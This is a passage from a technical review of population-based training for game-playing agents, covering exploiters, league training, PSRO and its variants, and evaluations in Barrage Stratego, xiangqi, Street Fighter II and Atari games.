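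Here the value is the main agent's estimate of its future reward, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the weight given to the estimate. The exploiter therefore does better by reaching positions where the main agent's estimate is low. In finished games, only the actual result counts.

The main agent's estimates can be wrong, so α has to be small. In Connect Four, an exploiter that learned only from these estimates failed to learn, but one with α at 0.01 learned faster than an exploiter that received only the final result. The researchers used the same value in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a smaller league that had no league exploiters.

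In a run of more than 100 hours, the new method produced 16 exploiters that each won at least 85% of games against their target, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters. The researchers also ran 24-hour leagues with four kinds of exploiter and compared the main agents from the best run of each kind. The agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters. It also won 70% and 66% against the agents whose exploiters earned extra reward for avoiding hits or landing them.

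This method may work less well against mistakes that the main agent's estimates do not reflect. KataGo often estimated that it was winning until just before it lost a large ring of stones. A reward based on those estimates would have discouraged an exploiter from setting that trap, although the reward for winning could still have outweighed this. A league that trains more exploiters in the same time may therefore still miss some kinds of weakness.

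Bairamian and colleagues compared the four final main agents only with one another. They reported no matches against people or against new exploiters like those that later beat Ding's league agents in Street Fighter II, so the winner's exploitability is unknown.

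## Policy-space response oracles: the algorithm, its guarantee and its cost

League training uses rules of thumb to decide how often an agent meets each stored opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead solve the game among the stored strategies and train each new agent against the solution. In a two-player zero-sum game, this eventually gives a Nash equilibrium if every step is exact. In practice, the new agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which can miss a weakness, as it can when training an ordinary exploiter.

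### From double oracle to PSRO

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle, the method that PSRO extends. Its example is a robot planning a route past sensors that an adversary places. The robot has too many possible routes to list, but once the sensors are fixed, fast algorithms can find the best one. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response, and double oracle uses one for each side. It solves a small game between a few routes and a few sensor layouts, finds each side's best response to the other's solution, adds both to the small game and repeats. For path planning, McMahan and colleagues found that such methods were at least ten times faster than solving the whole game directly.

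Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning, so the method could be used in games that have no fast best-response algorithm. PSRO starts with a player that moves at random and repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored strategies against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
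2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a stored strategy, and find its equilibrium. This gives each player a mix, meaning a probability for each stored strategy.
3. For each player, train a new agent against the other player's mix. Draw one opponent from the mix before each training game.
4. Add the new agents to the store, and play the pairings that are missing from the table.

Step 2 can use other rules to set the probabilities. Equal probabilities give fictitious self-play, and always choosing the newest opponent trains each response to beat the one before.

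Step 2 resembles Nash averaging, which cannot account for a specialist missing from the pool. Step 3 searches for such a specialist. PSRO outputs the final mix, and a player draws one agent from it before each game. As with fictitious self-play, a developer who enters only the newest agent loses the mix's protection.

### Rock-paper-scissors from rock alone

Suppose the store begins with only rock, and payoffs are +1, 0 and −1.

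| Stored strategies | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | 0 | Nothing wins |

Adding paper does not reduce exploitability. Rock loses to paper, so the equilibrium of the two-strategy table gives rock zero probability, even though rock is the only stored strategy that beats scissors. Exploitability falls only when scissors is added.

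Exploitability can also rise before it reaches zero. If scissors won 2 points against paper instead of 1, exploitability would rise from 1 to 2 and then fall to 0. A developer who stopped after adding the second strategy would have a more exploitable player than at the start.

PSRO still finishes quickly here. From the same start, fictitious self-play remained exploitable after six agents because it kept adding copies of strategies it already had.

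### The guarantee and its conditions

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite, the best responses are exact and the process runs for long enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a short argument for this. Suppose both players' best responses are already in the store. The current mixes are an equilibrium of the table, so neither player can gain by switching to a stored strategy. Each player's best response in the full game is among those stored, so neither can gain by switching to any other strategy, and the mixes are an equilibrium of the full game. Every other round adds at least one new strategy to the store, so the process must end because a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies.

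Learned responses weaken each part of this argument. If every response earns within ε of the best possible payoff, the final mix is an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. This is a special case of a result in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026). But in a large game nobody knows ε, because measuring it would require the exact best response.

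Counting strategies no longer works either, because a neural network usually gives each move a probability, so there is no finite list of strategies to exhaust. A new agent can differ slightly from every stored one and add nothing useful. The table also contains sampling error. For two evenly matched players with payoffs of ±1, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.03, so the mix may favour an agent that was merely lucky.

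Finally, "long enough" may be longer than anyone can afford, and the guarantee does not promise any progress before the end.

### When training finds no better response

With exact best responses, double oracle also has an exact stopping test. The NashConv of the current mixes is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and the process can stop when it reaches zero or an acceptable level.

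The test is no longer exact when responses are learned. A response that beats the mix is added to the strategies for the next round, but if the response gains nothing, either the mix cannot be exploited or the learner has failed to find a response that beats it. A PSRO run that stopped during a long stall in the learner's progress, like the one in the original cyclic exploiter's training in Go, could produce a very exploitable program.

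Bighashdel and colleagues reduced this risk in three simulated games with continuous movement, where exact best responses were impossible to compute. To evaluate a mix, they trained three responders for each player from different random starts and kept the best one. Each responder trained for 100,000 games, twice as many as a response got during PSRO. Three learners of the same kind can still all miss the same strategy.

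### How many rounds PSRO may need

Some equilibria require very many strategies. Suppose one player chooses a string of 20 binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The chooser's only equilibrium strategy is to make all 1,048,576 strings equally likely, so double oracle must store every one to solve the game exactly. It finds a good approximation much sooner. After about 200 rounds, each player has about 100 strings, and a best response guesses the chooser's string 1% of the time.

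Zhang and Sandholm also constructed games where even a rough approximation takes exponentially many rounds, although the equilibrium uses only one strategy. In one of these, both players pick a number, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number allowed.

If both players start from zero, the best response is one, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. The best response to one is two, and so on. The mix stays exploitable for 2 points per game until the store contains the highest number. If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits, each extra digit makes the game only slightly longer to describe but doubles the range of numbers the store has to work through. With 20 digits and random starting numbers, double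 oracle needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

This construction depends on describing the game compactly. Listing every sequence of moves, as a poker game tree does, would make the description enormous. Zhang and Sandholm's zero-sum example for game trees also needs unlucky starting strategies and worst-case tie-breaking. In that example, chance selects one of k small games, and for at least 2^(k−1) rounds one player can keep adding strategies that differ from the stored ones but score no better. Accepting only responses with a minimum gain would remove this problem, but nobody has shown whether it would guarantee fast progress in every game tree.

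Double oracle methods seem to need far fewer rounds in ordinary games than in the bad example. According to Zhang and Sandholm, they typically reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. One likely reason is that skills learned against one opponent often help against others, so a new agent can skip many intermediate steps. Bidding games are somewhat closer to the bad example, since the cheapest way to beat a fixed bid is often to bid slightly more. Fast progress towards strong play in a large game does not show that PSRO is close to an equilibrium.

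### Choosing strategies within a game

Ordinary PSRO mixes complete strategies before the game starts, so it can need many of them to represent a simple combination. Suppose chance sends both players to one of ten rooms, and each room has its own coin-matching game with different stakes. A player may need to choose heads 30% of the time in one room and 65% in another. Mixing "always heads" with "always tails" gives the same frequency in every room. To get all ten frequencies right, a player may need to mix as many as eleven complete strategies.

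Extensive-form double oracle instead lets the player choose separately in each situation among the moves that stored strategies make there. "Always heads" and "always tails" are enough, because together they provide both moves in every room. Zhang and Sandholm note that this method and the earlier, related sequence-form double oracle need a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. However, each round requires solving a game with many decisions instead of a simple table.

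### Keeping exploitability from rising

Anytime PSRO, from 2022, addresses the risk that stopping early leaves a worse player than before. It chooses the mix of stored strategies that does best against an opponent who can use any strategy in the game. With rock and paper in the store, this mix is one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors each win an average of 1/3 per round against it, and no reply wins more. Exploitability falls from 1 with only rock in the store to 1/3 when paper is added and 0 when scissors is added. In theory, exploitability can never rise, because a larger store still allows every earlier mix.

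Finding this mix exactly would again require best responses in the full game. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, explain how Anytime PSRO approximates it. The method trains a responder against the current mix and, at the same time, moves the mix towards stored strategies that do well against the responder. The probability of each stored strategy is proportional to

exp(η × its average result over its last 1,000 games)

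where η sets how strongly the mix favours good results. If the responder overlooks a weakness, the mix has no reason to avoid it, so the theoretical guarantee against rising exploitability no longer holds.

### Choosing responses that improve the store

A response can beat the current mix but add little that the store lacks. One remedy is to reward new agents for being different:

training score = payoff against the mix + λ × diversity

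The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. Some methods measure diversity by comparing agents' results against stored opponents, but Liu and colleagues point out that a wider spread of results does not necessarily bring the mix closer to equilibrium. PSD-PSRO instead rewards agents for choosing different moves, though this reward does not measure whether the new behavior is useful.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, argue that the problem comes from choosing a mix using only the payoff table. They prove that for any rule of this kind, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. They construct the game so that each new strategy is a best response to the mix the rule has just chosen and beats all the earlier strategies. The last strategy beats every other one,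 so it is an equilibrium. In a version with 100 strategies, PSRO needs at least 99 rounds, while a rule that knew the full game could finish in three. Like Zhang and Sandholm's number game, this game was designed as a worst case.

Global PSRO tests several possible additions before keeping one. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Take the usual equilibrium mix and several random mixes of the stored strategies.
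2. Train one network to respond to all of them, with the chosen mix as an input.
3. For each response, estimate how unexploitable a mix could become if that response joined the store.
4. Keep the response with the best estimate, along with the opponent trained to exploit the resulting mix.

Step 3 estimates the population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability of any mix of the stored strategies. The estimate uses the same kind of training as Anytime PSRO. The researchers tested the method on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and two sizes of Goofspiel. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, measured in payoff and averaged over the two seats. All the methods except Anytime PSRO used the equilibrium of the payoff table, although Global PSRO also considered other mixes. NeuPL represents all the stored strategies with a single network.

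| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSD-PSRO | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL | 0.337 | 0.225 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO reached 0.160 after 38.4 million steps, lower than ordinary PSRO reached after four times as many. In the smaller games, choosing a candidate at random instead of by its estimate made the results much worse, which suggests the selection step matters more than having many candidates. The diversity bonus did not help here, although it lowered the final figure with three other rules for choosing the mix. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO was sometimes slightly better than Global PSRO, probably because a few strategies cover most of such a small game.

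These figures describe the best mix available from the store, which an algorithm may not play. With rock and paper in the store, population exploitability is 1/3, but ordinary PSRO would always play paper and have an exploitability of 1. Zhang and colleagues also used extra training, outside the budgets in the table, to find a good mix for evaluation. In the large version of Goofspiel, that mix's exploitability was measured with a learned responder, so the figure would be too low if the responder missed a weakness.

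### The cost of the payoff table

Every new strategy has to play the strategies already in the store. With M strategies for each of two players, the table has M² entries, and the latest round added 2M − 1 of them. At 1,000 games per entry, a table of 100 strategies for each player takes ten million games.

The computation required grows much faster with more players, because the table needs an entry for every combination of the players' strategies. In an example from Liu and colleagues with four players and ten strategies each, the latest round adds 10^4 − 9^4 = 3,439 entries. At 1,000 games per entry, filling them takes about 3.4 million games, while training a new response takes only about 10,000 games.

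Lanctot and colleagues avoided storing the full table by training a fixed number of agents in parallel and updating the mixes from their games. Pipeline PSRO later built on this approach and was used to play Barrage Stratego, a small version of Stratego. Parallel training saves time but does not reduce the number of responses PSRO has to learn.

The method of Liu and colleagues fills the payoff table with results recorded while each new agent trains, so it needs no separate games. These results are approximate because the agent keeps changing. The method also limits the store to a fixed number of strategies, about 30 in its tests on Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. When the store is full, the method removes a strategy from the weakest cluster, using the clustering method of Czarnecki and colleagues. Removing the strategy with the lowest average result could be a mistake, because that strategy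 might be the only one that beats the strongest player in the store.

In two-player Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, this approach reached lower exploitability than the methods it was compared with, although its lead over PSD-PSRO in Leduc was small. Ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this approach in Leduc, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. In the three-player game, the researchers compared the methods by a skill rating because computing exploitability would have taken too much computation, so those results don't show how the approach performs in the worst case.

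If the store is too small, dropping strategies can remove one that is still needed, and the guarantee for double oracle assumes that none are dropped. The final mix is also harder to choose without an accurate payoff table.

### The cost of training responses

In games that take a lot of compute to learn, training the responses is likely to take more compute than filling in the table. Tseng and colleagues trained nine Go exploiters in alternating rounds. At the average compute used for each of those, a hundred responses would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than twice what KataGo's own training took.

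Bighashdel and colleagues reduced the number of training games by learning both players' responses from the same games. Ordinary PSRO trains each player separately, so 100 rounds of Leduc hold'em with 10,000 games per response take two million games. Their method, joint experience best response, records games in which both players follow their current mixes and learns both responses from them, so it needs only one million. Neither figure includes the games needed for the payoff table.

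This worked well in Kuhn poker, where the recorded games covered every situation. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability stopped falling too early. A best response may rely on situations that the current mixes rarely reach, and the recorded games contained few examples of them. Ordinary self-play leaves the same gap in experience.

The researchers improved coverage by making each player sometimes follow the response it was learning instead of its current mix. When players did this half the time, the method came close to ordinary PSRO's exact NashConv in Leduc with half as many training games. Random moves helped less. They worked best at a rate of 10%, and rates above 40% gave worse results than using none. Training separate responses in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games.

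Bighashdel and colleagues prove that these deviations add at most 2Rδ to the error of the final mix, where R is the range of possible payoffs and δ is the rate of deviation. The rate that worked best was one-half, at which this bound equals the full range of payoffs and so guarantees nothing. The good result in Leduc depends on the exact measurements, which are not available in large games.

### Language models that write responses as code

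A new strategy can be a program written by a language model instead of a trained neural network. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of a game, instructions for writing a player, and the code or a description of the opponents in the current mix, then wrote a program to beat them. The simplest version used the first program it wrote. Another allowed up to ten revisions based on test results, and a third used AlphaEvolve, a system that produces many variants of a program and develops the most successful ones.

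The researchers ran 20 rounds in two games. One was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, with 43 programs based on old competition entries as test opponents. The other was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em against three opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy, a strategy that always calls and a strategy that folds whenever possible. The table gives the average total winnings against these opponents and the result against the most difficult one.

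| Responder | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Rock-paper-scissors: worst | Leduc: average | Leduc: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | −25.2 | 49.3 | −4.4 |
| Language model with revisions, given descriptions | 99.3 | −31.6 | 43.8 | −9.8 |
| Neural network | −108.9 | −423.2 | 13.3 | −58.4 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

Language models did much better than the neural network in both games. People can also read the programs. One successful Leduc program estimated how often its opponent would fold and how often its own hand would win, and used both estimates to value a raise, much as local best response does. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs combined 32 ways of predicting the next throw.

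Hennes and colleagues call the worst result "within population exploitability", but it covers only opponents they had already chosen. In Leduc, the hardest opponent was always the near-equilibrium strategy, and Caen and colleagues found that such a strategy may win almost nothing from a very exploitable player. A loss of 4.4 over 100 hands is therefore weak evidence of how much a best response could win.

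Readable code could also make a program easier to exploit. If a rock-paper-scissors program does not randomise, anyone who has its code can predict every throw and win all 1,000. Hennes and colleagues did not train new exploiters against the final mixes. They also leave open whether the method would work in games as large as Stratego or StarCraft, where a description of the situation and the opponents may not fit in a prompt.

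## Barrage Stratego, xiangqi and Street Fighter II: population methods in large games

PSRO trains its responses one after another, which takes too long in a large game. Researchers have adapted it for Barrage Stratego, xiangqi (Chinese chess) and Street Fighter II. In Barrage Stratego they measured playing strength but got only a rough indication of exploitability. In xiangqi they also trained exploiters, though not very strong ones. The Street Fighter II study gives an Elo rating and a new exploiter's win rate for the same agents, and the two measures hardly agree.

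### Training several responses at once

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, sped up PSRO by training its responses in parallel. Their method keeps a store of frozen strategies and a queue of agents that are still learning:

1. The agent at the front of the queue trains against the equilibrium mix of the frozen strategies, as in ordinary PSRO.
2. Every other agent trains at the same time, against the equilibrium mix of the frozen strategies and the agents ahead of it. The system regularly recomputes these mixes, because the agents ahead keep changing.
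3. When the front agent stops improving, the system freezes it and adds it to the store. The next agent moves to the front, and a new one joins at the back.

Suppose the store holds only rock and two agents are in training. The front agent learns to throw paper. As it improves, the second agent faces less rock and more paper, so it begins to learn scissors before paper has entered the store. By the time the system freezes paper, the second agent has little left to learn.

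The method keeps PSRO's guarantee because only the front agent can enter the store, and it finishes its training against strategies that no longer change. If that agent learns an exact best response, the method is equivalent to double oracle. The other agents get only a head start, and they train against strategies that are still changing, so McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be smaller than the number of agents in training. As in ordinary PSRO, the guarantee is weaker when the responses are learned, because an agent that stops improving before it reaches a best response still enters the store.

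Two earlier ways of saving time can lose the guarantee even with exact best responses. The parallel method of Lanctot and colleagues never freezes its agents, so a small change in an early agent can disrupt every agent training against it. Rectified PSRO, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains each agent only against stored opponents it beats or ties.

A small game shows how Rectified PSRO can fail. Add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that wins 0.4 points against each of the other three. Starting from rock, Rectified PSRO adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. Rock then trains against rock and scissors, the two opponents it does not lose to. The best response to an even mix of these two is rock again, which earns 0.5 on average, while the fourth strategy earns 0.4. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method stops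 with a mix that loses 0.4 points per game to the fourth strategy. Ordinary PSRO would find that strategy in the next round, because nothing else wins against the full mix.

McAleer and colleagues tested each method in Leduc hold'em, where exploitability can be computed exactly, with three agents training at a time. Pipeline PSRO lowered exploitability, measured in payoff and averaged over the two seats, to 0.4. It took little more than half the time of a simpler parallel version in which all the agents trained against the same mix. The two earlier methods never reached low exploitability.

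### Barrage Stratego

Barrage Stratego is a short version of the board game Stratego in which each player secretly arranges eight pieces in the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board. When one piece attacks another, both players reveal the ranks and remove the weaker piece, or both pieces if the ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent without a move. An opponent who knew where a player usually put the flag could head straight for it, so good players have to vary their setups as well as their moves.

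After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO won 81% of its games against a program called Asmodeus, 70% against Celsius, 69% against Vixen and 65% against Celsius1.1, a later version of Celsius. The average of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 156 Elo points. No earlier program had done as well, but McAleer and colleagues note that the existing programs could not beat even intermediate human players. The result therefore doesn't show how well Pipeline PSRO would play against strong human players.

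The game tree, at around 10^50, is too large to compute an exact best response. McAleer and colleagues instead tracked how much each new response won against the mix it had trained to beat, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. These winnings fell as training went on, which they took as a sign that exploitability was falling.

Each response is a kind of exploiter, so the fall in their winnings is some evidence of progress. But winnings would also fall if the learners became harder to train and the system froze them too early. McAleer and colleagues did not report training a separate exploiter against the final mix, either for longer or with a different method, so their finished Barrage Stratego player has no exploitability figure.

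### Cycles in xiangqi

Xiangqi players try to capture the opposing king on a board of nine columns and ten rows. As in Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. By one common estimate, xiangqi is more complex than chess and less complex than Go.

*JiangJun* also found, using more than 10,000 online games, that cycles among human players are most common at middling ratings. The researchers grouped players by Elo rating and recorded the average result between each pair of groups. If two groups had never met, they used the result that the Elo formula predicts. This could hide cycles, because Elo predictions are always transitive. If two groups had met only a few times, luck could also have produced false cycles.

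The researchers also reported a cycle among three versions of an AlphaZero-style program from the same self-play run, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. (The paper names the wrong players for the third pairing, since as written that figure would contradict the first.) Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, the standard error of a win rate is about five percentage points, so two equal players could easily produce the 54% result. The cycle is plausible, but these games alone are not enough to establish it.

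### How JiangJun trains

JiangJun, the program that the paper introduces, combines AlphaZero's search and training with PSRO's way of choosing opponents. Instead of playing only its latest self, it repeats this loop:

1. The system draws an opponent from the equilibrium mix of a stored population.
2. The newest agent plays that opponent and learns from the games as AlphaZero does.
3. The updated agent plays every member of the population, and the system recalculates the equilibrium.
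4. The updated agent replaces the member with the lowest probability in that equilibrium.

The last step keeps the amount of computation manageable but can discard a strategy that training will need later. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could discard rock once paper has joined the population, even though rock will be needed to beat scissors.

JiangJun was trained on 90 GPUs, 78 of which generated games. The researchers tested it against an AlphaZero-style program that they considered about as strong as a 9-dan human player. JiangJun won 60% of these games after 227,000 training steps and 85% after 726,000.

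JiangJun also played people through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In the three months after training ended, it won 5,089 of 5,119 games (99.41%), drew three and lost 27. The agent was no longer learning, so players could in principle have found a weakness and used it repeatedly. The win rate does not show whether anyone tried, and the players were presumably much weaker on average than professionals.

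The researchers also examined the equilibrium mix of each program's saved versions after about 115,000 steps. In JiangJun's mix, the latest version had most of the probability, while in AlphaZero's the probability was spread almost evenly over many versions. They took this as evidence that JiangJun had overcome the problem of cycles. The result shows that JiangJun's saved versions no longer beat its latest one, but a specialist opponent from outside the population might still beat it.

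### An exploiter for xiangqi

Calculating exploitability in large games is "nearly infeasible", according to *JiangJun*. The researchers instead used AlphaZero's method to train approximate best responses to JiangJun and to an AlphaZero program, for about 150,000 steps on 40 GPUs. These opponents won 8.41% of their games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero program. The researchers report these raw win rates as exploitability and conclude that JiangJun is closer to optimal play.

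An exploiter that wins 8.41% of its games may not have found a weakness. Xiangqi games can end in draws, and the paper does not give the exploiters' draw rates. With a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the exploiter would average +0.08 if it drew all its other games and −0.83 if it lost them. The win rate may also be low because the exploiter was weak.

JiangJun's own results show how much the exploiter missed. JiangJun won 85% of its games against the AlphaZero program, so it averaged at least +0.70 even if it lost all the rest. The exploiter won 25.53% of its games, so it averaged at most +0.26. Assuming both tests used the same version of AlphaZero, the exploiter found well under half of a weakness that JiangJun had exposed just by playing well. The exploiter may have missed as much in JiangJun, and a longer search against a frozen copy would be a better test.

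### Both measures in Street Fighter II

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured both the strength and the exploitability of the same agents in Street Fighter II, a fighting game from the early 1990s. Two players try to knock each other out with punches, kicks and special moves. In these experiments both played the character Ryu, one starting on the left and one on the right. The agents saw only the screen and could perform each special move as a single action, so they didn't have to learn its button sequence.

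The researchers compared five training methods, all using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the learning algorithm. In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current versions. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one agent learns much more slowly than the other, which in theory helps the pair settle on an equilibrium. The other three methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side.

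The three population methods started from an agent that had learned to beat the game's hardest computer-controlled opponent. All the agents gained reward for causing damage and winning, and lost reward for taking damage. Damage to the opponent counted three times as much as damage taken, so one player's reward was not exactly the other's loss. The guarantees for fictitious self-play and PSRO assume a zero-sum game, so they do not strictly apply to this training.

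Li and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from matches among each method's five best agents on each side and the computer-controlled players. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it with PPO until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives the figures for the left and right sides. The exploiter's results are raw win rates averaged over three runs, so a perfect player would hold the exploiter to about 50%.

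| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Starting agent, trained only against the computer | – | – | 99% / 99% |
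| Computer-controlled player | – | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

On the left side, the league agent is rated about 600 points above the agents from independent learning, two-timescale learning and fictitious self-play, a lead that corresponds to a predicted win rate of 97%. Yet the new exploiter beat the league agent in 94% of games, compared with 96% against the independent-learning and two-timescale agents. On the right side, the league agent also lost 94% of its games to its exploiter, while the two-timescale agent, the lowest-rated of all at 584 points below the league agent, lost 90%. With payoffs of ±1 and no draws, a win rate of 94% puts the league agent's exploitability at 0.88 or more, assuming the two sides are equally favourable.

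A league agent can beat almost every opponent in its league and still have weaknesses that a new exploiter can find. At one stage of training, the right-side main exploiter beat all the earlier versions of the left-side main agent, but the current left-side main agent won most of its games against every right-side opponent except the current main agent. Against its own league, it appeared to have fixed the weaknesses its exploiters had found. Li and colleagues still found new ones by training an exploiter with PPO, the same algorithm the agents used. Angliss and colleagues had a similar result in competitive Pokémon.

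### Whether the population helped

Li and colleagues still conclude that PSRO and league training can make agents more robust, because they compare them with the starting agent. Exploiters won 99% of games against the starting agent on both sides. They won 94% on both sides against the league-trained agent, and 97% on the left and 88% on the right against the PSRO agent. A perfect player would hold exploiters to 50%. Relative to that baseline, league training removed about a tenth of the exploiters' advantage, while PSRO removed a little over a fifth on the right and much less on the left.

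The gains are small, and results vary by up to five percentage points between runs. They also do not show that keeping a population caused the improvement. Independent learning keeps no population and used less than a tenth of the league's training steps, yet exploiters trained against it won 96% and 91% of games, similar to the results against PSRO and league training. Fictitious self-play, which keeps a population, was slightly worse than the starting agent on the left. The gains may come from learning against an opponent that also learns.

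Li and colleagues also tested only the highest-rated agent from each method, which left out the protection that PSRO and fictitious self-play get from mixing several agents. The full mix might have been harder to exploit, because the exploiter could not have prepared for one fixed style of play. The test is fairer to league training, since its main agent is meant to play alone.

The agents' ratings were not especially high either. On the left, only the league agent had a higher rating than the computer-controlled player, and on the right none did. In the platform's single-player test, by contrast, one PPO agent learned to beat all 12 computer-controlled characters with win rates close to 100%. PPO was good at beating opponents that did not change. Frozen agents do not change either, which helps explain why the exploiters did so well.

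People could also beat the agents with simple tactics. The agents had learned to defend themselves when attacked, but a human who blocked their attacks and answered with low kicks at the right moments could win fairly consistently. This tactic required no special moves or computer-trained strategy, whereas human players learned the attack on KataGo from an exploiter.

### Exploiters for volleyball and Atari games

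Besides Street Fighter II, Ding and colleagues trained new exploiters in Slime Volleyball, a simple two-player volleyball game, and five Atari games. These tests first appeared in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) and are also in Ding's thesis. In these tests, unlike those in Street Fighter II, the exploiters played against the full mixes from PSRO and fictitious self-play.

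The 2022 paper proposed an alternative to populations called Nash-DQN. Its network estimates how much one player will earn for every pair of moves the two players could make at once. In each situation, these estimates form a small payoff table, and the method finds the table's equilibrium. It then trains the network to predict

reward now + γ × equilibrium value of the next situation's table

where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a player gains a point in the next situation if both players choose the same side and loses one if they differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning against an opponent who always goes left would value that situation at +1. Nash-DQN values it at 0, which is all a player can count on against a good opponent. A second version adds an exploiter during training, which steers games towards situations the main agent handles badly.

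Each method trained for 50,000 games of at most 300 steps. The researchers then trained exploiters from scratch for 10,000 games. The table gives the best average reward the exploiters reached in training, measured in each game's own points. All six games are symmetric, so the game value is zero and a reward above zero suggests a weakness. Neural fictitious self-play trains a network to imitate the average of an agent's past behavior.

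| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.9 | 89.3 | 27.6 | 85.2 | −74.6 | 36.9 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
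| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

The exploiters did better against PSRO than against self-play in four of the six games, although several of the differences are small. PSRO had been harder to exploit than self-play in two tiny, randomly generated games with three and six states. Ding reports that exploiters earned 0.13 and 0.57 against PSRO in those games, compared with 0.45 and 1.24 against self-play. The difference may be because PSRO divides its training among many responses, and 50,000 games may have been too few to train each one well in a video game.

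In Boxing, some self-play agents learned to hide in a corner of the ring and avoid all contact. This works against an opponent that has never learned to look for them there, so ordinary opponents could miss the weakness. Once an exploiter found out how to reach the corner, it quickly learned to win by a large margin. The Nash-DQN agents instead approached their opponent and fought.

The negative figures do not prove the 2022 paper's claim that several Nash-DQN agents are non-exploitable. In a symmetric game, an exploiter could break even on average by copying its opponent, so one that lost by 74.6 points in Boxing was far from a best response. The tests do show that, for a learner with 10,000 games of practice, Nash-DQN was much harder to exploit than the other methods.

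The researchers therefore gave the exploiters 50,000 games against the agents that had resisted them best. The exploiters still struggled in four of the five games tested, but in Double Dunk, a basketball game in which each agent controls two players, they found a weakness that the shorter test had missed. Nash-DQN also requires that both players can see the full state of the game, so it cannot be applied directly to Stratego or poker, where the opponent's pieces or cards are hidden.

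## Stratego: regularised self-play without a population

PSRO and league training add opponents to a population to expose weaknesses. Two programs for full-size Stratego, DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) and the academic system Ataraxos (2025), each use a single agent trained by regularised self-play instead. This method adds a penalty when the agent's policy moves too far from a reference policy. The penalty is meant to stop the cycling that makes ordinary self-play unreliable in games with hidden information.

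Each player has 40 pieces in full Stratego, compared with eight in Barrage Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible piece configurations at more than 10^33. The exact exploitability figures for these methods therefore come from much smaller games.

### How a penalty stops the cycling

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make a move more likely if its payoff has been above average and less likely if it has been below. A simple version multiplies each move's probability by e^(η × q), where q is the move's average payoff against the current opponent and η is the step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

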